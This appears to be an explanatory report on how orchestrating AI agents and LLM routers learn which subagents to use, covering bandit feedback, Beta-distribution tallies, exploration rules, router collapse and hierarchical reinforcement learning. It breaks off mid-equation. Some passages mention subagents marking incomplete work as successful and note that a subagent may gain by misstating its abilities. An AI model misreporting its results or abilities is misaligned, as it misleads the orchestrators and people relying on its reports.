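# How orchestrating agents learn to route around the weaknesses of their subagents

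## Orchestrators, subagents and what the orchestrator can observe

An orchestrator is an AI agent that splits a task into parts and hands some of them to tools or to other agents, called subagents. Commercial coding assistants already work this way. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes how the main agent in Claude Code edits files itself and sends subagents to search a large codebase, and OpenAI's *Subagents* recommends a similar division of labour for exploration, tests and log analysis in Codex. Some orchestrators also learn from results, sending more work to the subagents and tools that succeed and less to those that fail.

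Suppose a user asks a research assistant how much each of a country's five largest cities spent per head on public libraries last year. The orchestrator has a web search agent find the city budgets, a table reader extract the library spending from the PDFs, and a coding agent divide it by population. But the table reader mixes up columns whenever a header spans two of them. After getting a few absurd figures, the orchestrator stops calling it and has the search agent look for the same numbers in press releases and local news. The user gets an answer, but the table reader's fault hasn't been fixed.

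The assistant is invented, but real systems have much the same parts. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) describes Magentic-One as having an orchestrator that directs a web agent, a file agent, a coding agent and a terminal. The invented orchestrator was *routing around a weakness*, which means it avoided a kind of delegation because that kind had failed.

### The terms and the loop

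A tool is software, such as a search index or a calculator, that an agent calls with an input and that returns an output. Many systems have the orchestrator call subagents in the same way. At each step, the orchestrator can then act directly, delegate or finish, which is how *AOrchestra* (2026) sets up the problem. The orchestrator's policy is its rule for choosing among these options given what has happened so far. Formally, the policy assigns a probability to each available action in each state.

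A reward is a number that scores behaviour and that learning tries to raise. An outcome reward depends only on whether the whole task succeeded, however well or badly each part went. Liu and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, write the goal of a trained orchestrator as

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R - \lambda \sum_{\text{calls}} c_j\Big],$$

where $R$, between 0 and 1, scores the finished task, $c_j$ is the cost of a call to worker $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. $R$ arrives once, at the end. There is no term in $J$ for how good the table reader is, or for whether anyone finds out.

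A subagent can also give a confidence report, in which it states its probability of success before or after doing a task. Calibration is how closely these stated probabilities match actual success rates. A perfectly calibrated subagent succeeds on 70% of the tasks for which it states 70%, and likewise for every other probability. Language models are often miscalibrated, and they can be either overconfident or underconfident. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a broken search tool and asked for their chances of success if they kept searching and if they answered immediately. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances if it kept searching. Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chances if it answered immediately, while Llama-3.1-8B underestimated its own.

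Delegation runs in a loop:

1. The orchestrator receives the task. It sees the request and perhaps some notes from earlier tasks, but it can't see how hard the task will prove for its subagents.
2. It makes a plan: a set of subtasks, and which of them depend on which.
3. It chooses a subagent for a subtask, going by names, descriptions and sometimes past success rates.
4. It writes an instruction for that subagent.
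5. The subagent works and returns a result. The orchestrator reads the result but usually none of the work behind it.
6. After as many rounds of planning and delegating as the task needs, the orchestrator delivers an answer. A user, a test suite or an answer key may then score it.
7. The score, if there is one, changes something: a note in memory, an estimate of a subagent's success rate, or the orchestrator's own weights.

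### What the orchestrator doesn't see

A language model can observe only the text that reaches its context window, and very little text reaches an orchestrator when it delegates. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests delegation among eleven models. The chosen model gets its own standing instructions and the text of the subtask, with no earlier conversation, and the orchestrator gets back only the return value. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, describes nearly the same arrangement for ordinary subagents. The subagent receives a prompt and returns its final message, and its intermediate tool calls stay out of the main agent's context. This is deliberate, since a main agent that had to read every file its subagents opened would soon fill its context window. As a result, the orchestrator can get the same line of text from a table reader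 that guessed as from one that checked.

The description an orchestrator uses to choose a subagent can also be based on little data. One of the profile cards that Gao and colleagues showed to orchestrators gives Claude Opus 4.7 a pass rate of 82% on following domain policies, based on only eleven tasks. The standard error is about twelve percentage points, so another model with a measured rate of 70% might well be just as good.

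An orchestrator also has to judge whether a subagent's result is true. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that summarised documents with the help of a subagent, which returned five sentences per document and no source text. In some summaries the researchers replaced a headline claim with a false one, for example that the Transformer, a neural network design built on attention, uses convolution. On average the models repeated the false claim in their final answers 40.1% of the time. Some of this is reasonable, because orchestrators delegate to avoid reading the documents themselves. But the models also adopted false claims in 26.8% of the cases where they had answered correctly without any tool, which is harder to excuse.

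Even when a subagent reports honestly, its result may fit neither "success" nor "failure". *Beyond Rule-Based Workflows* (Ren, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of OWL, a system with hand-written routing rules, in which a web agent had to find the birth dates of all the winners of the television show *Survivor*. The agent found the winners, missed some of the dates and marked the subtask as successful. The later steps used the incomplete list, and the final answer was wrong.

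The final outcome mostly can't show the orchestrator which of its decisions were good, because one number has to cover many of them. If the library figures come out wrong, the fault may lie in the plan or in the subagent. Wu and Lu (2026), in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, describe a subtask that fails when a single worker handles it and succeeds when several workers pool their answers. The failure alone doesn't show that the division into subtasks was sound. Decisions also interact. Liu and Xiong note that a better worker early in a task may help only if a later worker gets to read its output, so either change alone looks worthless. A fairly good outcome can also follow poor choices. Across the conditions that Gao and colleagues compared, the share of delegations that went to the model with the best record on the relevant skill ranged from 7.5% to 29.5%, while average task quality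 hardly changed.

For this report, the most important thing an orchestrator can't observe is how the subagents it didn't choose would have done. If it gives a table to the coding agent, it finds out how the coding agent did but not how the table reader would have done. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for routers, programs that pick one language model for each query. Such a router observes the accuracy and cost of the model it called and "learns nothing about the alternatives". This is called bandit feedback, after the gambler at a row of slot machines who sees the payout only of the machine he plays. Most routers learn from logs that contain every model's score on every prompt. Deployment never supplies such logs, so Wei and colleagues hid all but one of the scores for each prompt during training.

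As a result, the orchestrator corrects overestimates more easily than underestimates. It keeps sending work to a subagent it overrates, and the failures lower its estimate, but it sends no work to one it underrates, so it sees no successes that would raise the estimate. For example, if the table reader fails on four of its first five tables and the orchestrator then drops it, its record stays at one in five even if the developers fix the header problem the next morning.

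Extra runs can supply the missing results. The orchestrator can explore by sometimes picking an option that doesn't look best in order to learn about it. Developers can put every subagent through the same set of test tasks, as Wu and Lu do before any real work begins. In training, they can also go back to a point in a finished run, make the orchestrator decide again from the same history and compare what follows, as Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) do in *E3-ORCH*. Rewinding like this is seldom possible for a deployed assistant with a user waiting.

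### Three ways around a weak subagent

The research assistant switched to *another plan*, one that doesn't require reading a table. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) does this by design. When execution fails, its planner collects the findings supported so far, returns to the original task and divides it up differently. The research assistant could instead have kept the subtask and given it to *another agent*, for instance by having the coding agent write a script that parses the PDF. It could also have set *an easier subtask*, asking the table reader only for each city's total budget, which has its own column, and then answering with a rough estimate of the library share.

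A change of agent shows up in any log of who did what. A change of plan is harder to spot, since the new plan may contain no step that the weak subagent could have done. Giving the weak subagent an easier subtask can make it look better, because its success rate rises while its ability stays the same.

An orchestrator can also respond to a subagent's failure by giving it better instructions instead of routing around the weakness. Ren and colleagues report a run in which a web agent could not find the oldest closed issue in a software project's repository. The orchestrator replied with the exact search query to use, and the same agent then found the issue.

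### Three time scales

Adaptation can happen within one task, across tasks through memory, or through training.

Within a task, orchestrators usually rely on progress checks. The orchestrator in *Magentic-One* (2024) keeps one ledger for the plan and another for progress. Each round, it checks whether the team is making progress and chooses which agent should go next. It also counts the rounds in which the team is stuck, and revises the plan when there have been enough of them. In many systems, the orchestrator can step in only after a subagent returns, which limits how quickly it can respond to trouble. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) gives a bound for the case where a subagent needs at least $H_{\min}$ steps to do coherent work and trouble is equally likely to start at any point in its run. The chance of stepping in within $\delta$ steps of the trouble is then at most $\delta /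 H_{\min}$. For example, if the subagent needs at least twenty steps, the chance of stepping in within five steps is at most one in four.

Evidence from the models tested so far suggests that capable models don't reliably drop a failing tool without being told to. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, agents labelled a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one question out of 284, although it answered 114 of them correctly when the researchers forced it to answer at that point.

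The researchers also gave some of the models a working backup search tool, so their situation was almost the same as the table reader's. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched after the first useless result. By the fourth action, Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions. None of the models became noticeably more likely to abandon the failing tool as bad results accumulated, until the surrounding software disabled it. Most of these models are small, and Claude Sonnet 5 did partly stop in response to the bad results, so the finding may not last. Agents also make the opposite error of giving up early. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) found this in 26.7% of the failed runs it sorted, compared with 48.6% in which agents repeatedly called tools after an error without recovering.

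The orchestrator's weights stay fixed across tasks, but its memory changes. In *Experience as a Compass* (2026), the orchestrator consults relevant lessons from a library of past successes and failures before it picks agents. Each lesson is a short text with a record of how often it has helped. Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, gave six agents one passage each, only two of which were useful, and let them consult one another over 40 questions. They saved statistics on which agents had been worth asking and reloaded them for 40 new questions. Agents with these statistics consulted other holders of useful passages more often, by 4.9 percentage points on one model and 4.1 on another, but the effect on final-answer accuracy could not be distinguished from zero. The statistics came from comparing each revised answer with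 the correct one, which a deployed orchestrator seldom has.

Training is the slowest of the three, and its effects last the longest. The developers run the orchestrator on many tasks and adjust its weights so that rewarded decisions become more likely. In Liu and Xiong's set-up and in *E3-ORCH*, the subagents' weights are frozen while the orchestrator learns. The table reader has the same weaknesses at the end of training as at the start, so the orchestrator can improve only by using it differently.

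### Why this is normally a good thing

An orchestrator's main job is to send work to the subagents that do it well. The router that Wei and colleagues trained averaged 70.8 across eight sets of tasks, compared with 68.5 for always using the largest model, at about a seventh of the cost. Ren and colleagues ran their own orchestrator and OWL on 165 general-assistant tasks, first with a strong model in every role and then with a weaker model in the worker roles. After the swap, OWL solved 15 fewer tasks, while their own system, which monitors progress and adjusts as it goes, solved one fewer.

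The result is impressive, but someone who looked only at the second system's final scores would hardly have known that its workers had got worse. A subagent's weakness may therefore go unseen once the orchestrator has learned to avoid it. Learned routing may also tend to favour routes that succeed more often but carry more risk. The assistant, for example, switched from city budgets to press releases because press releases were easier to read. Finally, if an orchestrator assigns work partly based on what subagents report about their abilities, a subagent may do better by misstating them.

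## Choosing an agent from its track record

The simplest orchestrator that learns from results keeps a tally of each subagent's successes and failures. It uses the tally to estimate each subagent's chance of success and gives the next task to the one with the highest estimate. But it can end up choosing the worse of two subagents forever.

### From a tally to an estimate

Suppose a subagent succeeds on each task with a fixed probability $p$ that the orchestrator doesn't know. The orchestrator starts with a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is. Its height is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the curve is flat, so every success rate is equally plausible.

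After each task, Bayes' rule multiplies the curve by the probability of whatever happened, which is $p$ for a success and $1-p$ for a failure. So a success adds one to $\alpha$ and a failure adds one to $\beta$. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures,

$$\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)\;\to\;\text{Beta}(\alpha+s,\;\beta+f),\qquad \hat p=\frac{\alpha+s}{\alpha+\beta+s+f},$$

where $\hat p$, the mean of the new curve, is the orchestrator's estimate.

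Suppose subagent A succeeds on 60% of tasks and subagent B on 80%. The orchestrator isn't given these rates, so it starts both at Beta(1,1), with an estimate of 1/2, and tries each once. A succeeds and moves to Beta(2,1), with an estimate of 2/3. B fails and moves to Beta(1,2), with an estimate of 1/3. The chance of this unlucky result is 12%.

A greedy orchestrator, meaning one that always takes the highest estimate, now sends everything to A. B's estimate stays at 1/3 because B gets no tasks. The orchestrator will go back to B only if A's estimate drops below 1/3, and for that A's further failures must at some point exceed twice its further successes by at least four. Let $x$ be the chance that the excess, $f-2s$, ever climbs by one. A failure (40%) raises it by one straight away. A success (60%) lowers it by two, which leaves three steps to climb. So

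$$x = 0.4 + 0.6x^3,\qquad x\approx 0.457,\qquad x^4\approx 0.044.$$

B therefore has about a 4% chance of ever getting another task. In the remaining cases, the orchestrator keeps using A and, on average, succeeds at one fewer task in every five than it would with B. More data doesn't help, since all of it is about A.

### Giving the losing subagent more trials

The orchestrator's developers can correct this by making it try B again. Suppose they force 20 more trials and B succeeds on 16, as expected from its true rate. B's distribution becomes Beta(17,6), and its estimated success rate is now 17/23, or about 0.74, which is higher than A's.

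Fewer trials would risk fewer failures but be less reliable. With eight trials, B would need seven successes to overtake A and would have only an even chance of getting them. With 20, it would need 15 and have about an 80% chance. But if B really succeeded only 30% of the time, 20 trials would produce about six fewer successes than using A, and in a deployed system real users would get the failures.

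Two standard methods decide when another trial is worth it. The upper confidence bound rule adds a bonus to each estimate for uncertainty:

$$\text{score} = \hat p + \gamma\sqrt{u},\qquad u=\frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the current counts, $u$ is the variance of the Beta distribution and $\gamma$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\gamma=2$, A starts at 1.14 and B at 0.80, so A gets the next task. Once A has handled 25 more tasks and succeeded on 15, the orchestrator is fairly sure of A's success rate, and A's score has fallen to 0.79. B's is still 0.80, so B gets the next task. Standard versions let $\gamma$ grow slowly with the number of tasks, so that the rule never drops a subagent permanently.

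Thompson sampling uses chance instead of a bonus. For each task, the orchestrator draws a random success rate from each subagent's Beta distribution and picks the subagent with the highest draw. Right after the unlucky start, B's draw is higher than A's one time in six. As results come in, the distributions narrow and the orchestrator picks the worse subagent less often.

Researchers compare such rules by their regret, which is the expected number of successes lost by not always using the best subagent. A greedy orchestrator stuck on A has a regret of $0.2T$ after $T$ tasks. For suitable versions of the other two rules, regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

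### Separate records for separate kinds of task

All of this assumes that a subagent has a single success rate. But the table reader in the library example fails on tables whose headers span two columns and may do well on others. A single tally would average its results on both kinds of table.

*CADMAS-CTX* (Qiao, 2026) describes a system that keeps a separate Beta distribution for each combination of agent, skill and kind of task. It sorts tasks into twelve kinds, called buckets, by difficulty (easy, medium or hard), whether they stand alone or belong to a chain, and whether they need tools. Most tasks fall into three or four of these buckets. After each subtask, a judge records success or failure, and the system updates only the matching distribution. A new agent's distributions start from its own stated confidence, which gets little weight but might give the agent a reason to exaggerate.

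In a simulation, Qiao gave one agent a 90% success rate on easy tasks and 25% on hard ones, and gave a second agent the reverse. Both average 57.5% on an even mix, so they would look the same in a single tally, however much data it held. The system with one record per skill sent every hard task to the wrong agent. With separate records for easy and hard tasks, it did so about 1% of the time.

Real models can differ in this way too, though less dramatically. On 200 coding problems, Qiao found that two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were nearly level on the easier ones, at 91.2% and 89.5%. On the harder ones, GPT-4o scored 38.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56.5%.

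The system's most informative test used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues from GitHub. One agent was good at quick local edits and the other at navigating a whole repository. When the system kept one record per skill, the quick editor's success on isolated issues led the system to also assign it chained ones, where a fix depends on several parts of the code, and the team solved only 8.4% of those. Separate records raised this to 18.2%, and the full system reached 24.8%. Results on isolated issues hardly changed.

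The difference between 18.2% and 24.8% comes from a penalty for uncertainty. CADMAS-CTX scores agents by $\hat p - 0.5\sqrt{u}$, subtracting the uncertainty term that an upper confidence bound would add. An agent hands over a subtask only if another agent's score exceeds its own by more than 0.05. Under this scoring, A in the earlier example would start at 0.55 and B at 0.22. A's score would then drift towards 0.6 as its record grew, and B would most likely never be chosen again. Qiao argues that the system's regret grows only logarithmically, citing the standard results for confidence bounds, but the guarantee for an upper bound depends on adding the uncertainty and doesn't carry over to a score that subtracts it.

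In one simulation, the penalty helped because Qiao had set the success rates so that the cautious choice was right. The specialists had no record on a new kind of task and succeeded at it 35% of the time, against 40% for a generalist. Thompson sampling chose wrongly on 4.5% of tasks and CADMAS-CTX on none. If the specialists had succeeded 80% of the time, the same caution would have kept the work away from them. The SWE-bench result, where Thompson sampling solved only 15.6% of the chained issues, is better evidence for caution. But the set had only about 115 chained issues, which left little time for exploration to improve later choices. An orchestrator that handles thousands of similar tasks has more reason to explore.

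Finer records also need more data. On GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, Qiao's system scored 38.1% with one record per skill and 44.2% with three buckets. With twelve buckets, its score fell to 39.5% because each bucket held too few results.

Wang and Shu (2026), in *MetaCogAgent*, combine the track record with a confidence report. Their three agents are all GPT-4 with different instructions, for reasoning, retrieval and coding. Tasks go to the agents in turn. Before starting, an agent states its confidence $c^v$, and the system looks up its past success rate $c^p$ on that type of task. The two combine into

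$$c = 0.6\,c^v + 0.4\,c^p.$$

If $c$ is at least 0.5, the agent does the task. Otherwise the system asks the other agents and gives the task to the most confident. If none of them reaches 0.5, all three solve it and vote. When an agent's stated confidence and its record differ by more than 0.3, the threshold rises by a fifth of the difference. For example, an agent that states 0.9 with a record of 0.4 has $c=0.70$, above its threshold of 0.60, so it does the task. With a record of 0.1, it has $c=0.58$, below its threshold of 0.66, so the system asks the other agents.

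After each task, the record moves a tenth of the way towards the result, $c^p \leftarrow c^p + 0.1(r-c^p)$, where $r$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A record of 0.5 becomes 0.55 after a success. Unlike a Beta tally, this gives old results less and less weight, which suits subagents whose abilities change. If the developers fixed the table reader, a few dozen new successes would outweigh its old failures, but the orchestrator would have to assign it those tasks first.

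Wang and Shu's system correctly answered 82.4% of 700 tasks that GPT-4 had generated and two people had checked. A single GPT-4 scored 65.3%, AutoGen, a widely used framework in which agents converse, scored 73.7%, and a plain majority vote of the system's three agents scored 77.1%. Learning from the track record added only 3.2 points, since the system still scored 79.2% with the records held constant. This may be because the three agents are copies of one model and have mostly the same weaknesses, which leaves less to learn about who is good at what.

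### Routers that predict a score for every model

Sorting tasks into buckets is a crude way to judge which ones are alike. A router can instead read each query, predict how well every available model would do on it, and pick the one with the highest predicted score within the user's budget. Most such routers learn from logs of every model's results, so they aren't missing results for any model, as happened with the unlucky subagent B.

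Routers can still leave most of the models largely unused. In *When Routing Collapses*, Lai and Ye (2026) tested routers on RouterBench, which has results for eleven models. As the budget grew, the routers sent nearly every query to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. An ideal router, which picks the cheapest of the equally good models, would have used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of queries. The routers showed much the same pattern on their training queries, so a failure to generalise isn't the main cause.

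The first version of the paper attributed the problem to a mismatch between training and use. The routers learn to predict a score for each model, but the choice depends only on which model ranks first. On 94.9% of RouterBench queries the best two models do equally well, so even a tiny error in the predicted scores can change the choice. This explains why the choice is unstable, but not why it goes to the expensive model, since random errors should favour the cheap model just as often.

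The latest version, retitled *When LLM Routers Overpay*, better explains why routers over-select expensive models. This happens only if cheaper models do equally well on some queries and the predicted scores consistently favour the expensive ones. Suppose the strong model is right on 80% of all queries and a cheap one on 65%. On an easy query both are right, and a perfect predictor would give both a score of 1. A real predictor is uncertain, so its predictions shift towards each model's average, and it might give the strong model 0.90 and the cheap one 0.85. The router then picks the strong model, and it does the same on the next easy query for the same reason.

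Lai and Ye tested this by adding random errors to the scores, and the expensive model won about 50% of the time. They then gave each model a small constant bonus in line with its overall ability, and the expensive model won 79.3% of the time on RouterBench. When they shuffled the bonuses among the models, the figure returned to about 50%.

They also split the scores of trained routers into two parts: each model's average over all queries, and the part that varied from query to query. A router trained to predict scores favoured the expensive model 97.6% of the time. Using only the averages raised this to 98.6%, while using only the varying part lowered it to 46.0%. A router trained to rank the models without regard to price still favoured the expensive one 81.6% of the time, so ranking alone doesn't fix over-selection, as the first version had suggested it would.

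Their router, EquiRouter, learns from pairs of models. For each query, training pushes the score of the clearly better model above the other's. If the two did about equally well, it pushes the cheaper model's score higher. Lai and Ye measured the lowest cost at which a router matches the strongest model's quality, as a percentage of the cost of using that model for every query. On RouterBench this was 89.1% for EquiRouter and 97.5% for the best rival, so EquiRouter cost 8.6% less. The first version of the paper had reported a saving of about 17%. On three other benchmarks, the savings ranged from 1.3% to 11.2%.

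These gains are modest and depend on the data. When Lai and Ye trained on 60% of RouterBench instead of 40%, two rivals were cheaper than EquiRouter. The preference for cheaper models also seems to matter less than the new explanation might suggest. Removing it while keeping the ranking raised costs by only 0.2% to 1.6%. Replacing the whole ranking objective with score prediction had a larger effect. The router then never matched the strongest model on three of the four benchmarks, though on RouterBench its best accuracy was only 0.06 points below the full version's. The original complaint about predicting scores may therefore have been partly right.

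A simpler fix, in which Lai and Ye trained a router to predict quality minus a penalty for cost, did worse. The router failed to match the strongest model on any of the four benchmarks. Because the penalty applies to every query, it steers the router away from the expensive model even when no other model can answer.

### Learning from the chosen model alone

*RouterWorld* (Li, Emelin and colleagues, 2026) tests a router that sees only the result of the model it called, as it would in deployment. The router chooses among seven open models with between 2 and 235 billion parameters. The main score gives full credit for choosing the fastest model that answers correctly, less for a slower model that answers correctly, and none for a wrong answer.

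In one test, the routers were trained on one model's result per query instead of full results. On average, their accuracy rose by 24.7 percentage points, but their main score fell by more than 0.16 because they chose much slower models. The most extreme case was Avenger, which groups similar queries and ranks the models within each group. With full results, it chose a correct model 45.9% of the time and scored 0.371. With one result per query, it sent every query to the largest model, which was right 89.1% of the time, and its score fell to 0.149.

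Unlike in B's case, every model had plenty of trials, because a uniformly random rule had chosen the model for each training query. Avenger's choice changed because Li and colleagues changed how it ranked models. With full results, it ranked them by a measure that included speed. That measure requires every model's result on a query, so in the other test Avenger ranked models by accuracy alone and chose the largest, which was the most accurate.

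Something similar happened to many of the other routers. With full results, they typically learned to name the fastest correct model. With one result per query, they trained only on queries where the randomly chosen model had been right, and they learned to name that model. The largest model is right on 89% of queries and the smallest on 33%, so the routers were trained to name the largest almost three times as often as the smallest, however slow it was. The log contained the speed of each model that ran, but their training didn't use it.

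A second test by Li and colleagues does involve exploration. The data came in five rounds, and after the first, each router learned from the results of its own choices. Two standard routers hardly improved, because each new round mostly added data on the models they already chose most. The score of BaRP, which Wei and colleagues designed for bandit feedback, rose from 0.294 to 0.320. BaRP learns a probability of choosing each model, and its training rewards some variety, so it keeps trying alternatives. The gain is small, and BaRP differs from the other routers in other ways too, so the result only suggests that exploration helps.

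Li and colleagues also replaced the random log with logs from three other routing policies, two of them based on Claude. No router trained on one of these logs beat the policy that produced it. If a policy seldom calls a model on some kind of query, its log can't show whether calling it more often would have been a good idea.

### A router that learned the commonest answer

Routers can also end up defaulting to the weakest model. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, ran four Gemma 4 models of different sizes on every query and used the second largest to judge all the answers. They then trained three routers on 12,000 everyday instructions to predict the cheapest model that had received full marks. For 79.3% of the queries, this was the smallest model.

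The three routers reached accuracies of 79.27%, 79.30% and 79.40% on new queries. They almost always named the smallest model, and always naming it gets 79.3%. When Garg and Sagtani replaced the information about each query with random numbers, accuracy was again 79.30%. Shuffling the correct answers made no difference either. The routers had learned which answer was most common and almost nothing about the queries.

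More trials couldn't have helped, because every model had already run on every query. The training objective counts each wrong label equally, so an uncertain router scores best by predicting the most common label. But sending a hard query to a small model gives the user a wrong answer, which is worse than the money wasted by sending an easy query to a large one. On medical exam questions, the smallest model picked the right option 42.9% of the time and the largest 83.3%.

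When Garg and Sagtani gave the rarer labels more weight, a router identified 54.8% of the queries that needed the largest model, up from none. Its overall accuracy dropped to 41.6%, because it also sent more than half of the easy queries to models they didn't need. Garg and Sagtani conclude that the task is learnable, which seems a little generous, since the router correctly identified an average of 31% of the queries under each of the four labels, compared with 25% for guessing. The query features it used, such as length and punctuation, may be too weakly related to difficulty.

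The labels were also flawed. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the judge gave full marks to 58.3% of the largest model's answers, although the model had picked the right option in 82.1% of the answers that could be checked. Every method in this section needs a way to decide what counts as a success, and a Beta tally based on a judge like this would converge on the wrong success rate.

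### Missing trials or the wrong objective

One way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is to ask whether the mistake would persist if the learner saw every subagent's result on every task. The greedy orchestrator's mistake would not, because it would see B's results and switch to B. The same is probably true of the routers that stopped improving on their own choices. Exploration can help in these cases.

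Full results don't prevent over-selection or the habit of naming the most common label, since the routers that showed these failures had full results from the start. These failures come from what training rewards, which can favor either large or small models. If training rewards quality and ignores price, the router tends to choose the strongest model when several do equally well. If training rewards naming the cheapest adequate model, and that is usually the smallest one, the router sends nearly everything to the smallest. Avenger's collapse has the same kind of cause, even though it appeared only when results were missing, because the missing results changed the objective.

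In a deployed orchestrator, a flawed objective can also leave the router with outdated results. A router whose objective makes it over-select the strongest model will collect results mostly from that model. If a cheaper model improves, the router has no new results that would show it. Fixing this would require both correcting the objective and running new trials of the models the orchestrator had stopped using.

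## How managers adapt to weak workers in hierarchical reinforcement learning

The subagents discussed so far mostly had fixed abilities, which the orchestrator only had to discover. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the worker is usually still learning while the manager learns to direct it. A low estimate of the worker's ability can therefore become wrong as the worker improves. But if the manager acts on that estimate by never assigning a kind of task, the worker gets no practice at it, and the estimate can stay accurate as a result.

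### Managers, workers, subgoals and options

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the policy into two levels. Every few steps, the upper policy, or manager, uses the current state to set a subgoal, which is a state for the lower policy to reach. The lower policy, or worker, chooses each action. The manager's reward comes from the task itself, while the worker's depends only on how close it gets to the subgoal, whether or not that helps with the task.

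Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced this arrangement in 1993 as feudal reinforcement learning, in which each manager sets tasks for the level below and rewards it for carrying them out. In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh described a different hierarchy, built from options. An option is a behaviour with its own policy, a set of states in which it can start and a rule for when it ends. The upper policy picks an option from a list, much as an orchestrator picks a subagent, so it doesn't have to name a state to reach.

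Many experiments with subgoals use the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with two motors in each leg. In Ant Maze, it has to walk around a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, a movable block is in the way, and if the Ant walks straight ahead, it jams the block across its path. In Ant Fall, it has to push a block into a chasm and cross on top of it.

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, designed the last two tasks to test a method called HIRO. HIRO's manager sets a new subgoal $g_t$ every $c$ steps, as a desired change in the positions of the ant's body and limbs. The worker's reward for moving from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ is

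$$-\lVert s_t+g_t-s_{t+1}\rVert,$$

the negative of its remaining distance from the target. The manager's reward is the task reward added up over the same $c$ steps.

### Why the manager's problem keeps changing

For the manager, setting a subgoal is an action, and the result depends on the worker. Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, write the probability of landing in state $s_{t+c}$ as

$$p(s_{t+c}\mid s_t,g_t)=\sum\prod_{k=0}^{c-1}\pi_{\text{lo}}(a_{t+k}\mid s_{t+k},g_t)\;p(s_{t+k+1}\mid s_{t+k},a_{t+k}),$$

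where the sum runs over every sequence of actions and states in between. The factor $p(s_{t+k+1}\mid s_{t+k},a_{t+k})$ describes the physics of the world, which stays the same. But $\pi_{\text{lo}}$ is the worker's policy, and every training update changes it. So the same subgoal, set in the same state, leads to different results as the worker learns. Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals*, compare this to two people working together while the words they use keep changing their meaning. It is still a core challenge for the field, according to *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026).

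Suppose a manager has to get a robot into the next room. The robot can squeeze through a narrow doorway in 10 steps, or take a detour of 25 steps. Arriving earns a reward of 1, failing earns nothing, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount of 0.99. At first the worker gets through the doorway 30% of the time and completes the detour 95% of the time. The two subgoals are then worth

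$$0.30\times0.99^{10}\approx0.27\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.95\times0.99^{25}\approx0.74,$$

so the manager rightly takes the detour. Later the worker gets through the doorway 90% of the time, and the doorway is worth $0.90\times0.99^{10}\approx0.81$. The manager should have switched once the worker's success rate passed about 82%. But it can learn this only if it still tries the doorway now and then.

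Even then, old experience can slow the manager's adaptation. Most of these methods store past attempts in a replay memory and train on them repeatedly, because robots collect experience slowly. If the memory holds 100 doorway attempts from the early worker, 30 of them successful, the manager needs about 620 attempts by the improved worker before the overall average passes 82%. A manager that tries the doorway in one run out of twenty would need more than 12,000 runs. Discarding old attempts would solve this but waste most of the data. Freezing the worker would also solve it, and *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) proves this for a lower level with nothing left to learn, but a frozen worker could never get better at the doorway.

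### Relabelling past experience

HIRO keeps the old attempts and changes what they are attempts at. Before the manager trains on a stored attempt, the algorithm looks for the subgoal that would make today's worker do what the old worker did. It picks the subgoal $\tilde g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1}\lVert a_i-\mu(s_i,\tilde g_i)\rVert^2,$$

where $a_i$ are the recorded actions and $\mu(s_i,\tilde g_i)$ is what today's worker would do in the same state. To save time, it compares only ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change in position that actually happened, and eight random variations on that change.

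Suppose that early in training, the worker aimed for the doorway and walked into the wall beside it. After more training, it would do that only if the manager had asked for a spot by the wall. HIRO therefore changes the recorded goal to that spot, so the manager doesn't treat the failure as evidence against choosing the doorway.

Nachum and colleagues trained HIRO ten times, for 10 million steps each. Its best policies succeeded 99% of the time on Ant Maze, 92% on Ant Push and 66% on Ant Fall. SNN4HRL, which trains its worker in advance and then freezes it, scored 0%, 2% and 0%. Without the relabelling, HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on Ant Push and Ant Fall.

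HIRO's relabelling removes outdated evidence about the doorway without adding new evidence. In *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) found that only 27.9% of the relabelled training inputs across 16 trained policies kept the subgoal that the manager had originally set. The manager learned about other subgoals from the rest.

Their own method uses old records to estimate what a chosen subgoal is worth with today's worker. It relies on the fact that a single movement has the same physical effect whatever the subgoal was at the time. Leaving aside runs that end early, the value of taking action $a$ with $t>1$ steps left before the manager's next decision is

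$$Q_t(s,g,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+V_{t-1}(s',g)\big],\qquad V_t(s,g)=Q_t\big(s,g,\mu(s,g)\big),$$

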